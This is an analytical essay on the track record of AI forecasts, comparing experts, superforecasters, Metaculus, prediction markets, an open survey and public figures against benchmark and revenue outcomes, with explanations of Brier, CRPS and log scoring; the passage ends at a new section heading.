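Between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI performance on several benchmarks. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, where the true scores fell far out in the upper tail of their forecasts, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

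The evidence that both groups underestimated AI progress is stronger than the evidence that the experts did better than the superforecasters. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that only five to nine AI experts answered the tournament's questions about advanced AI, compared with 27 to 34 superforecasters. If similarly few experts forecast the milestones, one or two of them could have changed the group's figures considerably.

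### Why the groups tied overall

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. To make this comparison, a scorer has to combine forecasts of probabilities, dollars, tons and years, whose errors have different units. The usual solution is to standardize the scores on each question:

standardized score = (participant's score − average score on that question) / standard deviation of scores on that question

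The scorer reverses the sign where a lower score is better. If the Brier scores on one question average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a participant who scored 0.15 is one standard deviation better than average. That participant earns the same credit as someone whose error about hydrogen prices was one standard deviation smaller than average. The scorer then averages each person's results over all the questions.

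The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, a participant 0.18 standard deviations above the median beats about 57% of the others. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put it at about the third percentile. General skill or knowledge therefore mattered a great deal, but it made little difference which of the two a participant had.

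The two groups probably tied because superforecasters were less accurate than experts about AI but more accurate about climate technology, which the resolved questions also covered. Superforecasters expected less technical progress than experts in both fields, which helped them on climate technology, where both groups expected too much. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Because the superforecasters' overall score combines both fields, it is a poor guide to how far to trust them on AI.

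Standardized scores also hide errors that everyone makes. If every participant had given the Olympiad medal a chance between 2% and 4%, all of them would have had very poor Brier scores, yet about half would have come out above average. Only a comparison with something outside the group can reveal such errors.

### Two simple rules and the benefit of a crowd

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

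A forecast of "no change" is very hard to beat on questions about unlikely events. Suppose ten events each have a 3% chance of happening, and none happens. Someone who gave each a 3% chance had the probabilities exactly right but scores slightly worse than a rule that gave them no chance. If the scorer standardizes each question separately, these tiny losses can count as much as a large error about AI, because standardizing divides by the spread of the scores, which is tiny when nearly all the forecasts are close to the outcome.

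The success of "no change" therefore reflects the mix of questions in the tournament. Predicting no change would have done very badly on the AI milestones, where even participants who expected progress underestimated it, and would have given the Olympiad medal no chance.

Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with a typical individual. The median also seems to have beaten "no change", though the evidence is weak, and it did not beat trend extrapolation. A simplified calculation with averages instead of medians shows why combining forecasts helps and where the help runs out. Let *b* be the error that all forecasters share and *s* the typical size of their individual errors, which are independent of one another. Then

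expected squared error of one forecaster = b² + s²

expected squared error of the average of n forecasters = b² + s²/n

If the forecasters' shared bias *b* and the spread *s* of their independent errors are both 0.2, one forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.08 and the average of thirty has 0.041. Adding more forecasters cannot bring the error below 0.04. If most participants underestimate AI, combining their forecasts makes the result less variable, but it will still be an underestimate.

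The institute also looked for a link between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-run risks, and found correlations close to zero. Its next large set of answers will come in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%. Only five AI experts answered it, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

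### A panel that answers every month

The tournament's participants answered its questions before most people had used a chatbot, with far less evidence about AI than forecasters had in June 2025, when the institute began its second project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Tetlock and Karger describe the panel's 339 experts as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for a year in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services.

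For most quantities, panelists give a central forecast and the values they think the result has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. They also write down their reasons. In the first three surveys, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each. About half of the variation in their answers came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from the uncertainty each expressed. The "median expert" is therefore the middle of a wide range. On whether AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a probability above 81% and another quarter gave one below 30%.

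Most of the panel's questions concern 2030 or later, but AI has already passed several of the forecasts. The clearest case is FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reports that the top score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of experts had a central forecast of 90% or more, so AI had already exceeded the central 2030 forecasts of about three quarters of them.

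Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, seem to have failed even faster. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted a top score of 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure of 33% almost immediately afterward.

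This result is less impressive than it looks, because the set had only 15 hard problems. A reader pointed out that the best earlier models had each solved one problem but together had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median expert's predictions were equivalent to about two problems in 2026 and five in 2030, and a model with a true success rate of one in three would often solve as few as three or as many as seven. Todd gives a later figure of 53% for the end of 2025, or eight of the 15 problems, which makes it much harder to blame luck for the panel's error about 2026.

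The third case is METR's time horizon, measured here at 80% success. When a survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This result exceeded the public's median and was within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

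Todd also found smaller misses outside the benchmarks. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but revenue had reached $100 billion by July.

These cases come from a skewed sample. A forecast for 2030 can already be shown to be too low, but it can't be shown to be too high until 2030, so the first errors we see will be underestimates even if the panel overestimates just as often. Todd also chose which questions to discuss after seeing results. Forecasts that have reached a fixed date, such as the 4% of work by the end of 2025, avoid the first problem because they could have been wrong in either direction, but there are few of them so far. A fair score for the panel would have to include every question with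 a given date, including those on which little happened.

The panel's forecasts suggest that superforecasters no longer lag behind AI experts the way they did in 2022. In the first surveys, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts did. By spring 2026, they expected slightly more progress on the time horizon, with a median forecast of 2028 for AI reaching eight-hour tasks at 80% success, compared with 2030 for the experts.

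### Is AI an exception to forecasting skill?

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where forecasting methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. He says top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Others doubt that there is an anomaly. If good forecasters consistently underestimate AI progress, we should move their dates for transformative AI earlier, but not if they were just unlucky once.

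Superforecasters may have trailed the experts on AI in 2022 because they tend to expect the status quo to continue, but this explanation fits the rest of the tournament badly. They built their records largely on geopolitical questions that resolved within two years, where the safest answer is often that nothing dramatic will happen. A general habit of expecting little change should have led them to expect too little progress in hydrogen and carbon capture, but they expected too much. It also doesn't explain why AI experts, who weren't trained on short-term geopolitical questions, made the same kind of error about AI.

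Todd offers a different explanation, based on errors in his own forecasts. He had not fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points sees an increase of two points and expects two more.

The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro fit this description. Starting from one problem in 15, or about 7%, the median expert expected a gain of about seven points by the end of 2026 and then just under five points a year until 2030. To compare this with steady progress on a logarithmic scale, we can convert the scores to odds, p/(1 − p), which can keep growing as the score approaches 100%. The expected rise from 7% to 14% multiplies the odds by about 2.28, from 0.071 to 0.163. If they grew by the same factor in each of the next four years, the result for 2030 would be

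odds = 0.163 × 2.28⁴ ≈ 4.4

score = 4.4 / (1 + 4.4) ≈ 81%

The median expert forecast was 33%. The forecasts look much more like a straight line than steady growth in the odds, though some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, and a median doesn't show how anyone reasoned.

Thinking in straight lines can't be the whole explanation, though, because the panel's time-horizon forecasts were close to a reasonable exponential curve. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April 20 and the end of December means doubling about every seven months. Todd's forecast of six hours implies doubling about every four months from the same starting point, so the two forecasts differ mainly in their growth rates. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older, slower trend, and that he often put his forecasts halfway between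 the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend. Averaging two plausible trends is sensible when you can't tell which will continue, so an error that results from it is not proof of poor judgment.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best records on AI capabilities got them by taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction, and that the same people did much worse on politics, geopolitics and culture. If so, forecasting AI capabilities is partly a separate skill, and superforecasters may lack it for the same reason that AI forecasters struggle with elections. Extrapolators may also have simply been forecasting during a period when the trends held. Their record can't show whether they would notice in time that a trend was about to break.

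The main argument against treating AI as an exception is that forecasters may have made a single error that affected several forecasts. Better language models raised scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together, and further progress in mathematical reasoning led to the Olympiad medal. The more closely these four outcomes were linked, the less surprising the tournament's results were.

| Probability of all four outcomes | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
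|---|---|---|
| If the outcomes were independent | about 1 in 32,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| If the least likely outcome guaranteed the other three | about 1 in 43 | about 1 in 12 |

The first row multiplies each group's four probabilities, and the second takes the lowest of them. Each group's probability for all four results together lies somewhere between the rows, probably nearer the second. Even in the second row, the superforecasters gave AI's actual progress very little chance. The experts gave it one chance in twelve, so the outcome is not strong evidence that their methods were faulty. The results favor the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of about 65 in the first row, but less than four in the second.

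A single shared error is a weaker explanation for why the underestimates continued. Steinhardt's forecasters were too low, as were the tournament's participants in 2022 and the panel on several benchmarks in 2025 and 2026, although by then everyone had seen the earlier misses. If forecasters had fully corrected themselves after each surprise, some later forecasts should have been too high. But there were only about three rounds of forecasts, and two of them overlapped in time. Even if each round had been equally likely to be too high or too low, all three would have been too low one time in eight.

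The evidence therefore suggests that forecasters tend to underestimate AI capabilities, though by less than the long list of misses would indicate. It does not justify moving every AI forecast earlier. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by 2026. Transformative AI is defined by such effects, so forecasts of it may not share the errors made about benchmarks. But the forecasters' success on GDP may mean little, since anyone assuming no change would have made the same prediction.

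### AI systems as forecasters of AI

AI systems now also make forecasts, and their results bear on the dispute because they have much more time for research than a human volunteer. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes a typical system as a leading language model inside a program that guides it through a long research process and provides tools for finding information and advice on when to hand parts of the work to other copies of the model.

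AI systems improved at forecasting faster than some prominent people expected. In autumn 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the statistician Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled humans on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). People who extrapolated the ForecastBench trend had long expected this to happen in 2026 or 2027.

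A live contest run by Metaculus gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten of the site's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by a negligible 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still took the top four places when people and systems competed individually.

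The claim of parity on ForecastBench has drawn objections. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues that the test compares improving machines with human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters who made those forecasts worked largely alone and rarely updated them, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the ForecastBench questions for which forecasters received a prediction market's current price. None of the 527 forecasters tested, human or machine, reliably beat that price, so a system could look expert on these questions by staying close to it. The Metaculus result is better evidence of parity because professionals and machines competed on the same questions in the same season.

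AI forecasting systems appear to underestimate AI progress, as people do. According to Alexander, in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI published its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September. One example can't establish how well AI systems forecast AI progress, but it is weak evidence against the idea that superforecasters underestimated it only because they lacked time to learn about the field.

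Shared error also limits what an AI system adds to a human panel. The systems learn from human writing and often use the same forecasts and news reports as the human forecasters, so both can share the error *b*, which averaging cannot remove. If superforecasters and AI systems agree on a late date for transformative AI, their agreement supports that date much less than agreement between two independent forecasts would.

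Many timeline forecasts are conditional, which makes them harder for AI systems. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and these experts were working on a benchmark to measure the gap.

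## How prediction platforms, an open survey and public figures did

Most AI forecasts come from people who were not selected for a tournament or expert panel. Anyone can enter a probability on a forecasting website or answer an online survey, and well-known figures make predictions in interviews and essays. These forecasts are harder to compare because forecasters on open platforms choose which questions to answer, and public figures also choose their own wording. Among these sources, Metaculus has the best-documented record.

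### Metaculus on AI questions

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts in two ways. The Community Prediction is a median that takes account of when people made their forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with good records and then moves the result closer to 0% or 100%. In 2023 Metaculus reviewed its resolved AI questions, 64 with yes-or-no answers and 88 with numbers or dates as answers.

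| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The baseline gives 50% to every yes-or-no question and spreads its probability evenly over the permitted range of every numerical one. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to numbers. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the result will be *x* or lower, and the range runs from 0 to 1, then

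CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{result ≤ x})² dx

where 1{result ≤ x} equals 1 if the result is *x* or lower and 0 if it is higher. In effect, the formula asks "will it be at most *x*?" for every possible *x* and averages the Brier scores. Lower is better. By this measure the Community Prediction removed 44% of the baseline's error on numerical questions, but only 17% on yes-or-no questions.

An analysis from March 2023 found a Brier score of 0.237 on a smaller set of yes-or-no questions and called the community's performance "near chance". Metaculus objected that such a score can simply mean the questions were hard. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives an event a probability *p* should expect a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.207 when *p* is between about 30% and 70%. In a simulation where the community's probabilities were exactly right, the community still scored worse than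 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

That is a good reply to "near chance", but it doesn't show that the forecasts were useful. As with the 2016 survey, a constant forecast could have done as well. If 29% of the questions had resolved yes, giving 29% to all of them would have scored about the same. Metaculus also averaged each score over the life of the question. A forecast that stands at 50% for one day and at 90% for the next two, before the event happens, scores (0.25 + 0.01 + 0.01)/3 = 0.09, so good scores may partly reflect updates made when the answer was already nearly clear. One reader pointed out that Metaculus had a conflict of interest in grading itself and asked for the data and analysis. A staff member referred the reader to the site's public data interface and offered to send the code.

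Open Philanthropy (2023) had less reason to flatter the site. It had commissioned 111 questions about AI progress in 2019, with prize money for accuracy, and by June 2023 it could score 69 of them. It used a version of the log score that compares the forecast with an even spread:

log score = log (density the forecast gave to the actual result / density an even spread would have given it)

Higher scores are better, and a forecast that scores zero did no better than the even spread. The AI forecasts averaged 0.701 when the questions closed, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. If the logarithms are natural, the AI forecasts typically assigned the true answer about twice the probability density that an even spread would, while forecasts across all numerical questions assigned it almost nine times as much. About 70% of the AI forecasts beat the even spread.

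The gap may partly reflect how wide a range the question writers set, which also affects the score. Doubling a range by adding values that nobody expects halves the density of the even spread, which adds 0.69 to everyone's score regardless of skill. If the ranges on other subjects were about four times as wide, that would explain the whole gap. On 11 numerical AI questions from a separate Metaculus project in 2019 and 2020, a group of top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.766. So AI questions don't always produce low scores, though 11 questions are too few to say why.

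The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. It may also have overestimated economic indicators slightly. The forecasts showed no sign of bias over all the questions together, but only because these opposite errors canceled out. The analysis measured bias by how much of each forecast's probability lay below the true result. If the crowd often expects too little, results keep landing near the top of its forecasts.

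Some of the overestimated quantities have little to do with AI progress. One set of questions used a list of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. The number of new papers in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. The errors on benchmark questions are more relevant, and they match those of the 2022 tournament.

### What a million forecasts add

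In October 2026 a team led by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University published a much larger test in the journal PNAS. It covered 1,014,122 forecasts made over ten years on Metaculus and three prediction markets, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The study's preprint, *The knowability of the future*, reports that the forecasts were well calibrated, so that events given a 70% probability, for example, happened about 70% of the time. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that this was already true a quarter of the way through a contract's life.

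However, the platforms gave too high a probability to events involving war, international relations and technology, and too low a probability to events involving elections. The technology result is compatible with the evidence that forecasters underestimate AI. Technology is a much broader category than AI, and a crowd may overestimate the chance of an announcement by a deadline but underestimate the chance of a high benchmark score. Le (2026) also found in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* that calibration varied with subject and time range across 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Good calibration across a million forecasts therefore doesn't show how well the same platforms forecast AI.

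Calibration has a further weakness, which Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, illustrates with sports. Every game without a draw has one winner and one loser, so someone who gives each team 50% is perfectly calibrated and has told us nothing. A useful forecaster also has to separate the events that will happen from those that won't. The Brier score measures both abilities, and it splits into three parts:

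Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

= calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Here *nₖ* is the number of forecasts made at probability *pₖ*, *oₖ* is the share of those events that happened, and *ō* is the share of all events that happened. Discrimination is large when events given a high probability happen much more often than events given a low one. Uncertainty depends only on how common the events were, so the forecaster can't affect it.

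Levermore's revised rulings on the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey of AI researchers give

0.0183 − 0.0206 + 0.2148 = 0.2125

The researchers gained slightly more from telling the tasks apart than they lost through poor calibration. That gain was also fragile, because about 70% of it came from the one task they had forecast at 90%.

Decker found that the prediction markets consistently beat the alternative forecasts he compared them with, except in sports, where the alternative was bookmakers' odds.

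### An open survey about 2025

In late 2024, during a debate over whether AI progress had stalled, the website AI Digest asked its followers to make forecasts about AI in 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that the survey ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. Most of them came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, according to Epoch AI, a research group that later analyzed the results. About 73% of respondents reported professional or academic experience in AI, though four-fifths of those had five years or less.

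They were also unusually sure that AI would soon matter a great deal. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The survey question covered every *cognitive* task, an easier standard than the one in the AI Impacts surveys, so their dates aren't directly comparable with the researchers'.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Figure given to respondents | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
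|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
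| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is a baseline set by human experts. The last column covers only respondents who gave a range they were 80% sure contained the result, fewer than half of those who answered each question. Across the five benchmarks, these ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average, almost exactly the 80% expected. For revenue and public concern, the average was 65%. All the ranges for a given question were checked against the same outcome, though, so these averages are based on only seven results.

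The survey's closest median forecast, 40% for FrontierMath, was within a point of the result because it combined two groups that erred in opposite directions. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the reported record jumped from 2% to 24%. The median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterward. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on the benchmarks as those who expected it later.

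Some results also depended on decisions about what to count. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later changed it to 72.6%. A major update during the year had also altered most of OSWorld's tasks. The RE-Bench result came from a model that had attempted only five of the seven tasks.

The ruling on one question mattered even more for the survey's forecasts about dangerous abilities. Respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would report higher risk levels under its own safety framework. Their medians were 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, and both levels rose. For help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the median was 30%. OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, and AI Digest said that this question would resolve as ambiguous, but Epoch AI later counted it as a yes. Without that question, the median forecasts have a Brier score of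 0.14, well ahead of the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%. With it, they score 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%.

### Why benchmarks were easier than effects in the world

Epoch AI concludes that respondents were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results on the effects of AI. It suggests they had better data for the benchmarks, where they could extend a series of published scores. Company revenue figures become public late and only in part, and polls had only recently begun to record concern about technology.

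Old data accounts for much of the revenue error. The survey's figure of $4.7 billion relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. By the end of the year the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw, while revenue actually grew about 4.75 times during 2025. The result was 1.9 times the forecast, and the two causes contributed about equally:

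30.4 / 16 = (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40

This assumes that respondents treated the $4.7 billion as current. Those who noticed the date could have allowed for the missing months.

The worst benchmark forecast had a similar problem. AI Digest told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%, but didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. The median forecast was 62%, and the actual score was 82%. Applying the same growth in odds to the 45% starting point gives 71%, which closes almost half the gap. Some respondents had also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

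Benchmarks also look easier to forecast than they are, because a score can't exceed 100%. A forecast of 62% can be at most 38 points too low, while a revenue forecast can be wrong by any multiple. Converting the scores to odds removes the ceiling. In odds, the Cybench forecast was too low by a factor of 2.8, a larger error than the factor of 1.9 for revenue. The forecasts for OSWorld and SWE-bench were off by factors of about 1.8 and 1.7, in opposite directions. Only the forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were close, and the FrontierMath one was partly lucky.

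A forecaster who assumed no change would have done very badly on all five benchmarks but would have beaten the median on public concern. Predicting concern was a different kind of task because respondents had to judge how much AI would improve, and also whether ordinary people would notice and then rank it above inflation or immigration. The later judgments can be wrong even if the forecast of AI's abilities is right. The same steps separate a forecast of benchmark scores from a forecast of transformative AI.

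The respondents expected fast progress, and the year was a fast one, but they still underestimated revenue by nearly half. However, they overestimated public concern by a factor of three, so they weren't simply too cautious about AI's effects. AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026.

### What company leaders and other optimists said

Grading public figures requires someone to find their predictions afterward and decide what they meant, whereas survey organizers write the questions before anyone answers. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 entries, counting four as misses and one as correct, a prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

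| Speaker and date | Words used |
|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, deep learning pioneer, at a Toronto conference, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" |
| Elon Musk, on X, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, in the essay *Reflections*, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" in 2025 |
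| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, at the Council on Foreign Relations, March 2025 | in "three to six months", AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" |

The exact wording of the predictions makes some of these rulings less clear. The ledger's label for Hinton's prediction is "Radiologists obsolete", but Hinton had predicted that AI would read scans better, and also told the audience that it might take ten years. Hinton's advice in the same speech, to stop training radiologists, would still have badly misled anyone who followed it. Altman wrote "may", so strictly speaking no outcome could have proved the prediction wrong. Amodei gave a number and a deadline but did not specify whose code the number covered. Musk's prediction is the clearest miss of the four. "Probably" implies a chance above 50%, and AI did not become "smarter than any single human" in 2025 by most people's understanding of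 the phrase.

One success in five is very little evidence that the leaders forecast badly. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a rate from a few cases, runs from about 4% to 62% here. The ledger's entries were also chosen for their prominence, and the most prominent predictions tend to be the boldest. Someone who makes five bold claims and gives each a 20% chance should expect one to come true. The leaders may have erred by sounding more certain than that, which a tally of hits and misses can't measure.

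Todd judges roughly the same group much more favourably. Comparing forecasts with 18 months of progress, he found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, AI experts less so, and that for the most part only company leaders had been too optimistic, "and only a little". His rule of thumb is that what the leaders predicted for six months' time would happen in six to 18 months. Both verdicts can fit the same predictions, because a prediction that comes true a year late is a miss in the ledger but a small timing error to Todd.

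Todd's allowance is generous, since it triples the waiting time and would move Amodei's latest date from September 2025 to September 2026. The extra year hardly matters to someone deciding whether a kind of AI will ever arrive, but it would have mattered a lot to a company deciding in March 2025 whether to hire programmers for the coming year.

Vague wording can make a prediction impossible to disprove. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a warning from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus, that humanity "has got about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines. Even if people are still arguing about this in 2028, nobody will be able to show that the decision hadn't already been made. In the same collection, the journalist Kevin Roose predicted that one or more AI companies "will claim they've created" artificial general intelligence, probably in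 2026 or 2027. Anyone can check whether a company makes such a claim, and statements by OpenAI's president in September 2026 came close to one. But Roose's prediction can come true without AGI existing, so it shouldn't count as a correct forecast of AGI.

### Grading oneself

Todd also graded his own forecasts, more openly than most. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and listed what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if current trends continued. Looking back, he judged about three of these informal forecasts on track and three or four too slow. He later made formal forecasts, with ranges, on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. He discusses five of them, and says that three outcomes fell within his range and two of his forecasts were much too slow.

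Todd clearly missed on two benchmarks. He expected scores of 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026, and AI had passed both a year early. His successes are less certain, because only his forecast of how much work AI would assist with by the end of 2025 had reached its date when he wrote. His forecasts of METR's time horizon and of AI company revenue were for the end of 2026, and he thought his revenue figure of $225 billion might be too high. The tally also leaves out his 7% forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem, which was a single probability with no range. A strict count in October 2026 would therefore be one success, two misses, two forecasts still open and one very poor probability.

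His willingness to publish large errors makes the exercise more credible. Still, the errors he admits support his article's argument that AI wasn't overhyped. He has long argued that AI is coming soon, so admitting that he underestimated it hurts his position much less than it would hurt a skeptic's.

Skeptics should be judged by the same standard. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's recent progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, called it "pure fantasy". The results of autumn 2026 proved Marcus badly wrong about the mathematics. His error is hard to measure because the phrase contains no date or probability. If he meant a 1% chance, the squared error is 0.98.

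Marcus's best-known criticism is harder still to grade. The title of his March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, doesn't specify what level of ability the wall represents or what would count as getting past it, so he can defend the claim by citing errors that language models still make, while his opponents cite what the models have learned to do since. Marcus made a much more useful forecast at the end of 2024, when he bet Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027.

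The roboticist Rodney Brooks avoids several of these problems. On January 1, 2018, he published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and he has graded it every New Year since. For most entries, he predicted that the event would not happen before a certain year, that it would happen by a certain year, or both. Because he fixed the list in advance and grades all of it, he can't leave out his failures.

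Brooks's format still favors a skeptic. He predicts, for example, that a robot "as intelligent, as attentive, and as faithful, as a dog" will arrive no earlier than 2048. Every year without such a robot seems to confirm the prediction, just as every year without transformative AI favors whoever gave it the lowest chance. Brooks gives no probabilities, so we can't tell how heavily to penalize him if the robot arrives in 2035.

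Brooks also judges his own predictions, so he has a stake in the answers that an outside judge wouldn't have. He also predicted that the generally agreed "next big thing" in AI *beyond* deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In January 2024 he marked this as correct, counting large language models as the next big thing. He explained his reading publicly, and it isn't absurd, since large language models were a major development and most people first noticed them in 2023. But they are a form of deep learning, so a stricter judge would have left the question open.

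### Choosing which predictions to count

Suppose someone makes 20 predictions, giving each a 50% chance, and ten come true. An admirer could accurately list five of the successes and a critic five of the failures, so the same well-calibrated person could appear to have a record of five out of five or none out of five.

Selection can also happen without any intent to mislead. HN Predictions' *What Hacker News said would happen, and what actually did* has graded 5,807 predictions from a technology forum, of which 41% came true. The site also searches for earlier comments that foresaw current news stories. This search can only find successes, and among thousands of predictions it will nearly always find some. One match is a comment, made a week before Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, that the company would probably do so that month. Another is a prediction that Bitcoin would "crash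 in 2026", which the site matched to a fall below $60,000 without defining a crash. The 41% figure is fairer, but without probabilities or a baseline it could reflect poor judgment about easy questions or good judgment about hard ones.

Grading far more predictions reduces the role of luck but doesn't make them equally difficult. The Prediction Archive uses AI to find and grade tens of thousands of predictions by public figures. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Prediction Archive*, was surprised to find himself the highest-ranked individual. The archive ranks people by Wilson score, which depends on both the accuracy and the length of their record. The score is usually the lower end of the Wilson interval, so someone with 90 correct predictions out of 100 gets about 83%, and someone with ten out of ten gets 72%.

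This correction for small numbers is sensible, but it also rewards people for making many safe predictions. A commentator who correctly says a hundred times that the economy won't collapse next month would outrank someone who gave AI a 40% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026, even though the second forecast was far more informative. Tabarrok also suspects that some of the statements the AI marks as predictions are remarks about current events, and advises taking the numbers "with a grain of salt".

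## Does short-range accuracy predict long-range accuracy?

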